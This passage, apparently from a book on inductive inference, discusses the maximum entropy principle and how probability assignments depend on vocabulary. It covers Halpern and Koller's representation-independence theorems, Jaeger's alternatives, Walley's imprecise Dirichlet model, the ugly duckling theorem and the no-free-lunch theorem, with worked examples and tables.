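Evidence is sometimes an average or a proportion rather than a list of observations. Someone may know only that a die has averaged 4.5 over a long run of throws, or that half of all birds fly. Such a fact doesn't exclude any outcome of the next throw, so there is nothing to condition on. It does exclude many probability distributions over the outcomes, but usually leaves many others. In 1957 Jaynes proposed choosing the remaining distribution with the greatest entropy.

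### The most even distribution that fits

If n outcomes have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, and its maximum is log n, when all n outcomes are equally probable. Without constraints, the maximum entropy rule therefore agrees with the principle of indifference.

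A fair die averages 3.5, so an average of 4.5 rules out equal probabilities. Calculus shows that entropy is greatest when each face's probability is a constant multiple of the one before, and a multiple of about 1.449 gives an average of 4.5.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Giving probability 1/2 each to 4 and 5 would also produce an average of 4.5, but that distribution has an entropy of only 1 bit. It would rule out a six, although nothing in the evidence supports doing so.

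### Colours and birds

Halpern and Koller use two examples to show how the rule depends on vocabulary. Suppose we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only proposition in the language, there are two outcomes and the rule gives it a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has the propositions "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, there are eight combinations of truth values. Seven of them make the object colourful, so the probability is 7/8. These combinations include objects that are both red and blue. If an object can have at most one colour, the outcomes are red, blue, green and colourless, and the probability is 3/4.

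The second example is the statement that half of all birds fly. Let x be the probability that a thing is a bird, and let h(x) be the entropy of the division between birds and everything else. In the vocabulary "bird" and "flies", the statement splits the birds' probability equally between fliers and non-fliers, which adds 1 bit of entropy within the birds. Nothing constrains the other things, so the rule splits their probability equally too. The total is

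H = h(x) + x + (1 − x) = h(x) + 1,

which is greatest when x = 1/2.

In the vocabulary "bird" and "flying bird", things that aren't birds form a single outcome, with no entropy inside it. The total entropy is now H = h(x) + x. Its slope is log₂((1 − x)/x) + 1, which is zero when x = 2(1 − x), so the probability of a bird is 2/3.

Counting cases gave the same two answers, but maximum entropy can also handle statistics that counting cannot. Suppose 90% of birds fly. The entropy of whether a bird flies falls to 0.47 bits, and the probability of a bird becomes 0.41 in the first vocabulary and 0.58 in the second. In the first vocabulary it was 1/2 before the statistic was added, so learning what proportion of birds fly has lowered the probability of a bird. This is odd, because the statistic gives no information about how many birds there are.

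### Which changes make no difference

Some changes of description don't affect the probabilities the rule assigns. The example in the next table is a die known only to have six faces, which lands on either the left or the right half of a tabletop.

| Change | Probability of a six |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 |
| The faces get new names | 1/6 |
| The vocabulary gains a lamp unconnected with the die | 1/6 |
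| Someone learns that the lamp is on 90% of the time | 1/6 |
| Every face splits into "left" and "right" | 1/6 |
| Only the six splits into "left" and "right" | 2/7 |

The row in which the vocabulary grows illustrates language invariance, which Carnap's m-star lacks when applied to every language. Adding the words "red", "blue" and "green" to a language that already has "colourful" leaves the probability that a thing is colourful at 1/2, because half of the sixteen combinations are colourful. The probability rises to 7/8 when we add the definition that a thing is colourful exactly when it is red, blue or green. The definition rules out eight combinations, and seven of the remaining eight are colourful. It raises the probability even though it does not imply that anything is or is not colourful.

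The reason for this pattern lies in a quantity called relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p departs from a prior q:

D(p, q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ).

One way to update a prior distribution q on a constraint is to choose the distribution p that satisfies the constraint and has the smallest relative entropy to q, D(p, q). If the constraint only excludes some outcomes, this is ordinary conditioning. If q gives each of n outcomes probability 1/n, then D(p, q) = log n − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of p, so minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising entropy. The maximum entropy rule therefore updates a uniform prior.

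Halpern and Koller prove that this kind of update gives matching answers in two descriptions for every constraint exactly when the two priors match. Uniform priors match only if the translation splits every outcome into the same number of parts, so the maximum entropy rule is invariant under those translations but not others. Someone who wanted to keep the probability of "colourful" at 1/2 could start with 1/2 for colourless and 1/6 for each of three exclusive colours. All later updates would then agree with those of someone who used only the word "colourful".

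*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) includes weights on outcomes in the definition of entropy. Suppose Mr X distinguishes outcomes 1, 2 and 3, while Mrs Y cannot tell 2 from 3. Maximizing unweighted entropy, he gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 and she gives it 1/2. If she gives the merged outcome a weight of 2, she also gets 1/3 for outcome 1.

Grünwald also offers a way to reconcile the two answers, by treating them as betting strategies. A gambler reinvests all his money in each round of a lottery that sells tickets on every outcome at equal odds. If he knows only that the true distribution satisfies certain constraints, he gets the best guaranteed growth rate by dividing his money according to the maximum entropy distribution. Mr X's lottery has three tickets and Mrs Y's has two, so it makes sense for them to divide their money differently. This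 removes the contradiction, but neither number then has to be a good estimate of the probability of outcome 1. Grünwald accepts this and suggests that a maximum entropy distribution may be wrong but still useful for some predictions.

Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, argues that the maximum entropy rule is not at fault. In 1987 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld described throws of a die by the number on top and by whether it is less than, equal to or greater than the sum of the visible side faces. By his count this gives fourteen possible views, only one of which has a 1 on top, so the probability of a 1 falls from 1/6 to 1/14. Paris replies that the constraints given to the rule mention only fourteen exclusive outcomes and would fit a fourteen-sided solid equally well. Someone who knows that the object is a cube has left that knowledge out of the constraints. If she adds the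 same comparison for every way of renumbering the faces, the symmetry between them returns and the probability of a 1 is again 1/6.

This is a fair reply about the die, where the missing fact is easy to name. It helps less with "colourful", because it isn't clear what either speaker has left out. Paris admits he has no precise test of relevance and omits facts about his dog from the problem on a "gut feeling".

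### What the axioms assume

The best-known defences of the rule derive it from axioms. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson assumed that a reasonable method picks the distribution that maximises some function, and asked which function. They required a unique answer that doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled. They also required that treating independent systems separately or together gives the same result, and that information about one subset of the outcomes doesn't affect the relative probabilities within another.

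The requirement about labels is the most important invariance here. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, go through the proof and show that this requirement makes the function symmetric, so swapping the probabilities of two outcomes never changes its value. The function therefore treats all listed outcomes alike, regardless of how the list was made.

The proof also had gaps. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, found that their axioms did not imply minimum relative entropy for discrete outcomes, and added an axiom that the prior should not change if new information is consistent with it. Jos Uffink argued in 1995 that the original axioms also allow the Rényi family of entropies.

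Paris and Vencovská (1990) derive maximum entropy without assuming that the agent maximises anything. The agent must choose one distribution that satisfies given constraints on her probabilities. Among other things, renaming the outcomes or learning irrelevant facts must not affect her choice. If she knows only how probable S and T each are given U, she must treat them as independent given U. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, lists a further condition, obstinacy, under which learning something she already believes changes nothing. Maximum entropy is the only rule that meets all of Paris and Vencovská's conditions.

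None of these conditions requires the inferred probabilities to stay the same when a single proposition is replaced by a disjunction such as "red or blue or green". Paris showed that no rule that always picks a single distribution can have this invariance, and *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (2015) concludes that it was pointless to criticise maximum entropy for lacking it.

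In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to derive all the axioms from the idea that equivalent problems should get the same answer. Their example is inferring how many people are in each room of a building whose three floors have 4, 3 and 2 rooms. If the information concerns only floors, the inferred floor totals should be the same as if nobody had mentioned rooms. This and similar requirements lead to minimising a divergence from some set of background weights, where the divergence generalises relative entropy. A further axiom about reweighted totals, such as the rent for each floor, singles out relative entropy and excludes Uffink's alternatives. If relabelling the components must also make no difference, the weights are uniform and the method is maximum entropy.

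Uniform weights over the nine rooms give the first floor 4/9, and uniform weights over the three floors give it 1/3. The answers for floors agree only if the person who ignores rooms still weights the floors by their number of rooms (4, 3 and 2). The axioms strongly support relative entropy as a way of updating, but they support uniform weights only after someone has decided which outcomes to treat alike.

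### The centre of mass

Another rule, called centre of mass, averages all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, giving equal weight to equal volumes of them. Jaeger points out that this amounts to ordinary Bayesian conditioning from a uniform prior over the possible distributions. The same prior produces Carnap's m-star, and it causes the same trouble when the vocabulary grows.

If someone learns that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9, the centre-of-mass rule gives 0.75, the middle of the range, and maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value closest to 1/2. Jaeger then adds the proposition "the coin is a quarter", about which there is no information. This changes the centre-of-mass answer, as the next table shows for this and similar propositions.

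| Propositions | Outcomes | Maximum entropy | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Heads and one other | 4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Heads and two others | 8 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Heads and nine others | 1,024 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With more outcomes, most of the distributions lie close to an even split between heads and tails, so the average moves towards the endpoint of the range nearest to 1/2. Jaeger calls this failure of language invariance "quite disturbing", but he thinks the rule captures something that maximum entropy misses.

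He argues that people can learn from the fact that they received this information and not some other. Whoever reported the range from 0.6 to 0.9 probably tossed the coin many times, saw about 75% heads and allowed a margin for error. Similarly, suppose the early news in a two-party election is that one party has at least 5% of the vote and the other at least 55%. The smaller party's share is then between 5% and 45%, and maximum entropy picks 45%. If the report comes from a partial count of 60% of the votes, a better estimate is 5/60, or about 8%. The centre-of-mass rule gives 25%, which is also far from 8% but at least isn't at the edge of the range.

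Paris answers a similar objection with a race between two horses. Someone who knows nothing about them gives each a probability of 1/2, so she already believes that the first is at least as likely to win as the second. If she writes that belief down as a constraint, the first horse's probability must lie between 1/2 and 1, and the centre-of-mass rule raises it to 3/4, although she has learned nothing. Paris agrees that hearing of 750 heads in 1,000 tosses should change her mind about a coin, but he would count that as additional knowledge. Jaeger's examples are convincing because we know how people report coin tosses and elections, and he concedes that their specific answers rely on such knowledge. The examples are good reasons to model the source of the information, but they don't show that averaging is right when the source is unknown.

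### Continuous quantities

For a continuous quantity with density p, the natural formula replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. This entropy depends on the choice of parameter, because changing the parameter changes the density inside the logarithm. The table illustrates this with van Fraassen's cube factory, giving the entropies, in bits, of two distributions, with sides in metres and volumes in cubic metres.

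| Distribution of cubes | Entropy using side | Entropy using volume |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Uniform in volume | 0.38 | 3.00 |

The distributions are the same in both columns, but their order reverses. Someone who measures sides will choose the first distribution and someone who measures volumes will choose the second, so they disagree just as they did under the principle of indifference.

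Jaynes's repair was to include a background measure m, and to maximise

−∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

As with reference priors, the effects of a change of parameter cancel, so the same distribution has maximum entropy on every scale. Jaynes reached this formula by starting with a finite set of points and adding more and more of them, with m representing how densely they fill each part of the range. Like Mrs Y's weight of 2, m accounts for how finely each region has been subdivided.

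If there are no constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution is m, rescaled to total 1. For the cubes, this distribution is uniform in either side length or volume, depending on which one the points are evenly spaced in. The measure is therefore a prior, and maximising entropy cannot supply it, because m is an input to the calculation. Jaynes looked for m in the symmetries of each problem, as he did with the thrown straws.

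## What full independence from representation costs

Jaynes's background measure makes the maximum entropy distribution the same on every scale, but someone has to choose the measure first. A fully representation-independent method would give the same answers in every vocabulary without such choices. In 1961 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a similar requirement as a test for inductive methods and used it to defend the one he favoured. Halpern and Koller recount that a commentator pointed out that Salmon's method failed the test. Salmon proposed a second method in 1963, but Halpern and Koller's theorems imply that it cannot be representation independent in their sense either.

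### Narrowing down the distributions

The theorems apply to methods that start from a knowledge base, a set of statements about probabilities. The statement "the coin lands heads with probability between 0.6 and 0.9" rules out every distribution that gives heads a probability outside that range. An inference procedure selects some or all of the remaining distributions, and a conclusion follows if it holds for every selected distribution.

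The most cautious procedure, entailment, selects every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. For the coin, it yields only the range from 0.6 to 0.9, while maximum entropy selects the single value 0.6. Entailment never goes beyond the evidence, so it is often useless. If at least 90% of birds fly, it gives no information about whether red birds fly, because they might all be among the birds that don't.

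Halpern and Koller call a legitimate translation a faithful embedding. When there are finitely many outcomes, it replaces each outcome in one description with one or more outcomes in another. The replacements must not overlap and must together cover the new outcome space. For example, "colourful" might become "red, blue or green", while "colourless" stays as it is. One event then includes another after the translation exactly when it did before. A distribution that gives "colourful" a probability of 0.7 corresponds to every distribution in which the probabilities of red, blue and green add up to 0.7.

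A procedure is representation independent if translating a knowledge base and a conclusion under any faithful embedding does not change whether the conclusion follows from the knowledge base. Entailment satisfies this condition.

### Three colours and one number

Suppose a procedure gives "colourful" the probability α when nobody knows anything about the object. One faithful embedding translates "colourful" as "red", and "colourless" as "blue, green or colourless". A representation-independent procedure must therefore give "red" the probability α. Similar embeddings give α to "blue" and to "green". The three colours exclude each other, so "red, blue or green" has probability 3α. But another embedding translates "colourful" as "red, blue or green", so this must also have probability α. Hence 3α = α, and α must be 0. But yet another embedding swaps "colourful" and "colourless", so "colourless"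 must also have probability 0. This is impossible, because the probabilities of "colourful" and "colourless" must add up to 1.

Giving a range instead of a number doesn't solve the problem. If the procedure assigned "colourful" a probability of at least 0.1, then in a vocabulary with eleven colour words each colour would have a probability of at least 0.1, for an impossible total of at least 1.1. An upper limit below 1 fails for the same reason, because it gives "colourless" a lower limit above 0.

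Halpern and Koller prove a general version of this result for knowledge bases that contain only facts. They show that every representation-independent procedure is "essentially entailment" for such a knowledge base. If the procedure concludes that a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the knowledge base already entails that it lies between them or equals one of them. For the coin, such a procedure could exclude the values 0.6 and 0.9 themselves, but could not conclude that the probability is below 0.8.

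When the knowledge base contains only facts, each event is certain, impossible or open. For an open event, a representation-independent procedure can add at most that the probability is neither 0 nor 1. One such procedure does add this, at least for countable outcome spaces, which is why the theorem includes the word "essentially".

The facts can include statistics about an actual population. Suppose that exactly 90% of the birds on an island fly, and that Tweety is a bird on the island. Most people would say that Tweety flies with probability 0.9. A representation-independent procedure can conclude only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

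### From a quarter to a third

The theorem about facts does not extend to knowledge bases that contain probabilities. Halpern and Koller give an odd counterexample. If the knowledge base contains only the constraint that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, their procedure infers that the probability is at least 1/3. In all other cases, it infers only what the knowledge base entails. Translation changes the event but not the bound of 1/4, so the procedure is representation independent, even though it has no good reason to raise the bound to 1/3. Representation independence therefore allows some conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that they are sensible.

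Robustness is a stronger requirement. A procedure is robust if adding a statement with no logical consequences in the old vocabulary never changes the procedure's conclusions in that vocabulary. Halpern and Koller prove, under mild assumptions about which knowledge bases the procedure accepts, that every robust procedure is essentially entailment for every knowledge base.

A raffle illustrates the proof and shows why the odd procedure isn't robust. Thirteen people enter, and Ann's probability of winning a prize is at least 1/4. The procedure raises this lower bound to 1/3. We then learn that exactly four of the thirteen will win, and that each of the other twelve also has a probability of at least 1/4. This doesn't narrow the range for Ann, because even if she were certain to win, the others could each have a probability of 1/4 of winning one of the remaining three prizes.

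A robust procedure would therefore still have to give Ann a probability of at least 1/3, and by the same reasoning everyone else too. But with four winners the thirteen probabilities add up to 4, which is less than thirteen times 1/3. The odd procedure avoids the contradiction by using entailment for the longer knowledge base, so the added information changes its conclusion about Ann.

In 1995 Halpern and Koller claimed that a much weaker condition than robustness was enough when combined with representation independence. They report that Jaeger refuted this claim with a procedure similar to the odd one. The abstract of their 2004 paper still describes the result in words close to the old claim, so readers can easily take the result to be stronger than it is.

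### Independence by default

People often treat two things as independent when they know of no connection between them. Halpern and Koller state a minimal version of this assumption. If the knowledge base concerns only one subject, S is an event in that subject, and T is an event in a subject with a separate vocabulary, then an inference procedure must conclude that Pr(S and T) = Pr(S) × Pr(T). Maximum entropy satisfies this condition, but Halpern and Koller prove that no representation-independent procedure can.

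Two coins are enough for the proof. Suppose we know only that the first coin lands heads with a probability a between 1/3 and 2/3. Let b be the unknown probability that the second lands heads. If the coins are independent, the probability that they match is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which lies between a and 1 − a whatever b is. The procedure therefore concludes that the coins match with a probability of at least 1/3.

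We can also describe the situation by the first coin and whether the two coins match, and translate "match" as "a four-sided die lands on 1". The first coin keeps its description, so the knowledge base doesn't change, and the die must have a probability of at least 1/3 of landing on 1. The same bound holds for each of the other numbers, because "match" could instead be translated as landing on 2, on 3 or on 4. The four probabilities would then add up to at least 4/3, which is impossible.

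The proof works because independence depends on which events are treated as separate subjects. If the two coins are independent and each lands heads with probability 2/3, then whether they match depends on the first coin. They match with probability 2/3 if it lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails. Someone whose basic words were "first coin" and "match" would instead treat those two as independent by default. If everything is green or blue, "grue" is related to "green" in the same way, because a thing is grue exactly when it is both green and examined before t, or neither.

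The theorem also implies that no procedure that learns facts by conditioning can both ignore unrelated facts and be representation independent, because ignoring a fact about an unrelated subject then amounts to treating it as independent of the question.

### Choosing which translations to respect

One possible reply is that faithful embeddings include translations nobody should care about. Halpern and Koller give an example, adapted here to a village. The embedding translates "x has measles" as "x has measles, and so do the people called c1 to c100", so "someone has measles" becomes "someone has measles, and so do c1 to c100". Logically this adds nothing, because all hundred names might belong to the same person. But anyone who assumes that different names usually belong to different people will now think it much more likely that a given villager has measles.

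A better definition might exclude such cases, but Halpern and Koller doubt that it would avoid the theorems. The argument about colours uses only very natural translations, and they report that their proof methods worked for every definition they tried. They propose instead that people decide which translations are reasonable and require invariance only under those.

Their method starts from a set of priors for each vocabulary and updates each prior by relative entropy. A conclusion follows if it holds in every updated distribution. As with single priors, two vocabularies give matching answers for every knowledge base exactly when their priors match. Two sets of priors match when every prior in each set has a counterpart in the other.

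This works because the relative entropy between two distributions has one part that compares the totals for each group of outcomes and another that compares the shares within each group. Changing the totals is enough to satisfy information about "colourful" alone, so the update leaves the shares of red, blue and green within "colourful" as they were. If the priors agreed about "colourful" before the update, they still agree about it afterwards.

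A speaker can get the invariances she wants by adding priors to her set until each one has a counterpart under every translation she considers reasonable. Suppose she wants "colourful" to have a probability of 1/2 both before and after she divides it into red, blue and green, and has no opinion about how that 1/2 is split among the three colours. Her set for the finer vocabulary can then contain every distribution that gives "colourless" a probability of 1/2.

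"Colourful" now has a probability of 1/2 in both vocabularies, but "red" may have any probability from 0 to 1/2. If she learns that the object isn't green, the probability of "colourful" may also be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how much of its prior probability came from green. With a single prior that gave each colour 1/6, it would be 2/5. Including every prior that gives neither 0 nor 1 to any open event would make her answers invariant under all faithful embeddings, but it would leave her with only essential entailment again.

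The same method can preserve independence by default. Suppose the speaker treats colour and weight as separate components and starts with all the priors that make them independent. If she learns that 30% of things are red and half are heavy, she concludes that 15% are red and heavy. She gets the same figure if she divides "red" into "crimson" and "scarlet", because this changes only the colour component, or if she lists the components in a different order. Halpern and Koller prove that such product priors are invariant under all faithful embeddings that work within each component, and under reorderings of the components.

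The theorem does not cover translations that mix the components, as "grue" mixes colour and time, so her answers may change under them. The speaker therefore has to decide in advance which subjects are separate. Until someone gives her statistics, she has no estimate of what proportion of things are red. She can conclude only that the proportion is the same among heavy and light things.

### Walley's intervals

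The statistician Peter Walley applied a set of priors to Carnap's problem of predicting the next observation. His imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) is the subject of a tutorial by Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. Like Carnap, Walley adds a fixed number of imaginary observations, which he calls s, but instead of spreading them evenly he considers every way of dividing them among the categories. (Each division corresponds to a prior called a Dirichlet distribution.)

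If n_i of n observations fell in category i, the probability that the next one does is lowest when none of the imaginary observations belong to that category, and highest when all of them do. It therefore ranges

from n_i/(n + s) to (n_i + s)/(n + s).

In Walley's example, someone draws marbles from a bag and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. One of the six is red, so with s = 2 the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8. The table below compares this interval with the probability from spreading two imaginary marbles evenly over the available colour words.

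| Number of colour words | Spread evenly | Walley's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ("red" and "not red") | 0.250 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

The number of categories doesn't appear in the interval formula, so dividing or merging categories doesn't change the interval. Before the first draw, the interval runs from 0 to 1, as one would expect from the theorem about facts. It narrows as evidence accumulates, and after 100 red marbles in 200 draws it runs from 0.495 to 0.505. As Bernard points out, a single symmetrical prior for "red" and "not red" gives 1/2 both before any draws and after these 200, so one can't tell from the number alone how much evidence it is based on.

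The model can learn from facts because its invariance is limited to translations that group the colours in the same way for every draw. The invariance does not extend to words like "grue". Suppose a new word applies to red marbles in the first six draws and to blue ones afterwards, while another word does the reverse. The first word applies to one of the six marbles already drawn, so the model gives it an interval from 1/8 to 3/8 for the seventh. But the word applies to the seventh marble exactly when that marble is blue, and in the ordinary vocabulary the interval for blue is 3/8 to 5/8.

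Someone also has to choose s. If s is close to 0, the model behaves like Haldane's prior, and a single red marble makes another almost certain. As s grows without limit, the interval approaches the full range from 0 to 1, however many marbles are drawn. With s = 1, the interval for red in the example is 1/7 to 2/7, about half as wide as with s = 2.

### Outcomes taken from the information

Jaeger made maximum entropy representation-independent by first dividing the outcomes into the coarsest groups that can still express the information in the knowledge base. His method then applies maximum entropy to those groups and accepts every way of dividing a group's probability among its members.

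His example is the statement that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. Ordinary maximum entropy gives life a probability of 1/2 if "life" is a single proposition, but 3/4 if it means "plant life or animal life", because three of the four combinations then involve life. The information distinguishes only life from no life, so the modified rule gives 1/2 in both vocabularies. It allows the probability of plant life to be anything from 0 to 1/2.

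This rule can satisfy the theorem about facts because it reaches no such conclusion until the knowledge base includes a probability. The rule is therefore discontinuous. If the probability of life on Mars is constrained to be at most 0.999, the rule gives 1/2, but a limit of 1 excludes nothing and leaves the whole range from 0 to 1. Jaeger defends the jump by arguing that even a very weak numerical constraint introduces a concept that the outcome space should take into account.

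The rule also loses obstinacy, so learning something one already believes can change the answer. Suppose someone who has concluded that life on Mars has a probability of 1/2 now learns that plant life has a probability of at most 0.8. She already believed this, since plant life can't be more probable than life. But her information now distinguishes between plant life, animal life only, and no life. The rule gives each a probability of 1/3, so the probability of life rises to 2/3. The answer still depends on which distinctions appear in the information, even though it no longer depends on which ones the vocabulary contains.

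The rule only partly preserves independence. If the information caps the probabilities of life on Mars and of heads on a coin toss at 0.9 each, the rule gives a probability of exactly 1/4 that both are true. If the information doesn't mention the coin, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Jaeger proves that his construction preserves a weak kind of independence, in which the lower limit for both being true is the product of the separate lower limits, and the same holds for the upper limits.

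### Defaults without numbers

Jaeger also extended representation independence to nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, someone who knows that Tweety is a bird and that birds normally fly will conclude that Tweety flies, but withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Some of these logics do much better than probability at representation independence. *An Analysis of The Role of Syntax in Inductive Inference* (Heyninck, Booth and colleagues, 2025) studies their invariance, using essentially the same class of translations as faithful embeddings.

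System Z, one of the methods Heyninck and colleagues study, ranks possible situations by the most serious default each one breaks. More specific defaults, such as those about penguins, count as more serious. Another method, lexicographic inference, also counts how many defaults a situation breaks at each level of seriousness. They prove that both methods give the same answers under all these translations.

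They can do so because an event is as plausible as the most plausible situation in which it happens, whereas its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those situations. If "colourful" is split into "red", "blue" and "green", each colour can be as plausible as "colourful" was, and so can "red, blue or green".

Under lexicographic inference, if the defaults fall into two groups with separate vocabularies, facts about one subject never affect conclusions about the other. But this independence makes the conclusions depend on how the defaults are written. The two defaults "the lamp normally works" and "the heater normally works" hold in the same plausibility rankings as the single default "the lamp and the heater normally both work". If the heater breaks, a person with the two separate defaults still expects the lamp to work, while a person with the combined default has no expectation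 either way. Heyninck and colleagues prove that if a method's rankings depend only on which defaults each situation satisfies, breaks or leaves untested, the method cannot both keep separate subjects independent and treat all such equivalent lists of defaults alike.

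## The ugly duckling and no-free-lunch theorems

Halpern and Koller leave the speaker to decide which translations her method should respect. To avoid deciding, she might give every predicate she can define the same weight, so that "grue" counts for as much as "green". In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this makes every pair of things she can tell apart equally similar. In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a related theorem, that giving every possible pattern the same weight makes all machine-learning methods equally good.

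### Two swans and a duckling

Watanabe named his theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is. Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

Suppose a language can distinguish n kinds of object, which are the atoms of the earlier sections. Predicates that are logically equivalent, such as "white" and "not unwhite", count as one. To specify a predicate, we say yes or no for each kind, so there are 2^n predicates. If a predicate has to be true of two particular kinds, n − 2 yes-or-no choices remain, so 2^(n−2) predicates are true of both, whichever two kinds we pick.

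A white swan with a ring on its leg, a white swan without one, and a grey duckling without one are three kinds of bird, which allow eight predicates.

| Predicate | Ringed swan | Unringed swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and not white | no | no | no |
| Ringed | yes | no | no |
| White and not ringed | no | yes | no |
| Grey | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| Ringed or grey | yes | no | yes |
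| Not ringed | no | yes | yes |
| White or grey | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair of birds shares "white or grey" and one other predicate. The swans share "white", the ringed swan and the duckling share "ringed or grey", and the unringed swan and the duckling share "not ringed". If we measure similarity by dividing the number of predicates true of both birds by the number true of at least one, every pair scores 2/6, or 1/3. Blumson shows that the score is 1/3 for any finite number of kinds.

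A speaker could have a single word for "ringed or grey", though that hardly seems a way for two birds to be alike. This speaker could then define "ringed" as that word together with "white", just as a grue speaker can define "green". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of the same dependence on language and proves a theorem that covers both.

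Goodman reached the same result in 1972 by counting classes of things instead of predicates. The philosophers of biology James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny later concluded from the argument that nobody can classify organisms by overall similarity.

### Weighting the predicates

One response is to deny that every predicate stands for a real property, but Blumson shows that several versions of this idea fail. Leaving out predicates that are true of nothing doesn't change the score, because such predicates never contributed to it. Counting only the most specific predicates, such as "white and not ringed", gives every pair a score of 0, because no two kinds share such a predicate.

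The philosopher David Armstrong accepted conjunctive properties, provided that something has both parts, but rejected disjunctive ones. Suppose that "white" and "ringed" are both properties and that some bird has both. Then "white and ringed" is a property too. But "white" is logically equivalent to "white, or white and ringed", a disjunction of two properties, so Armstrong's rule excludes it. This contradicts the assumption that "white" is a property, unless "white" and "ringed" are the same property. Under his rules, each thing therefore has at most one property, and things with different properties share none.

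Blumson's own solution keeps all the predicates but gives them different weights. If "white" has a weight of 3 and every other predicate a weight of 1, the swans score 4/8 with each other, and each scores 2/8 with the duckling. But if "not ringed" gets the 3 instead, the unringed swan scores 4/8 with the duckling and only 2/8 with the other swan.

Goodman thought that such weights reflect what people find important, while Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural. Blumson doesn't choose between them, but suggests that a conjunction should weigh at least as much as each of its parts, and a disjunction at most as much. "White or grey" then weighs no more than "white". This rule doesn't determine which of "white" and "ringed or grey" should weigh more, because neither entails the other. Gärdenfors saw no way to define similarity by counting shared properties, and used distances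 instead.

I think counting all predicates equally is also a way of weighting them, and needs a defence as much as any other. Equal counting gives the same scores whichever predicates are basic, as long as the language distinguishes the same kinds, but the scores do depend on which kinds it distinguishes. In a language without the word "ringed", the two swans are of one kind and share every predicate, so they score 1. Adding the word lowers their score to 1/3.

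### The no-free-lunch theorem

In machine learning, a learner is a rule that takes labelled examples and returns a guess for every input, including inputs that were not among the examples. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their error on those unseen inputs. If there are finitely many inputs, each with one of two labels, his theorem implies that:

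averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, with equal weight on each, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the unseen inputs.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, two of them seen. Suppose a botanist has tested red and blue berries and wants to know whether black ones are safe. The table lists all eight possibilities and how three learners do on the black berries. (The last column matters later.)

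| Red | Blue | Black | Copies the blue label | Reverses the blue label | Always guesses "safe" | Weight under m-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong | right | 1/4 |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right | wrong | 1/12 |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right | right | 1/12 |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | wrong | 1/12 |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong | right | 1/12 |
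| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right | wrong | 1/12 |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right | right | 1/12 |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | wrong | 1/4 |

If the red and blue berries are both safe, only the top two rows fit the evidence. They differ on the black berries, so any guess is right in one row and wrong in the other. Every other test result also leaves two rows that differ on the black berries, so each learner is wrong in four of the eight rows.

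In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) apply the same counting to larger problems, with n inputs and k labels. After a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit. For any unseen input, each label is correct for exactly 1/k of these functions.

Wolpert's best-known example compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In both, scientists hold back part of their data and train several methods on the rest, but cross-validation keeps the method that does best on the held-back part, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The theorem implies that the two are equally good on average. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is hard to construct actual problems on which anti-cross-validation does better, and hard to imagine a scientist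 who would prefer it. But he adds that nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe the ugly duckling theorem as a precursor of this one. The two are closely linked because a yes-or-no label for every input amounts to a predicate, so the possible labellings are the 2^n predicates that Watanabe counted. Half of the predicates true of the ringed swan are also true of the other swan, and half are also true of the duckling. If an unknown predicate is equally likely to be any of the eight, learning that it is true of one swan provides no evidence about whether it is true of either of the other birds.

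### Equal weight on state descriptions

The rows of the berry table are state descriptions, so Wolpert's uniform average is m-dagger, which Carnap had rejected because a person who uses it never learns from experience. George Boole made a similar point in 1854 about a bag of balls, each equally likely to be black or white.

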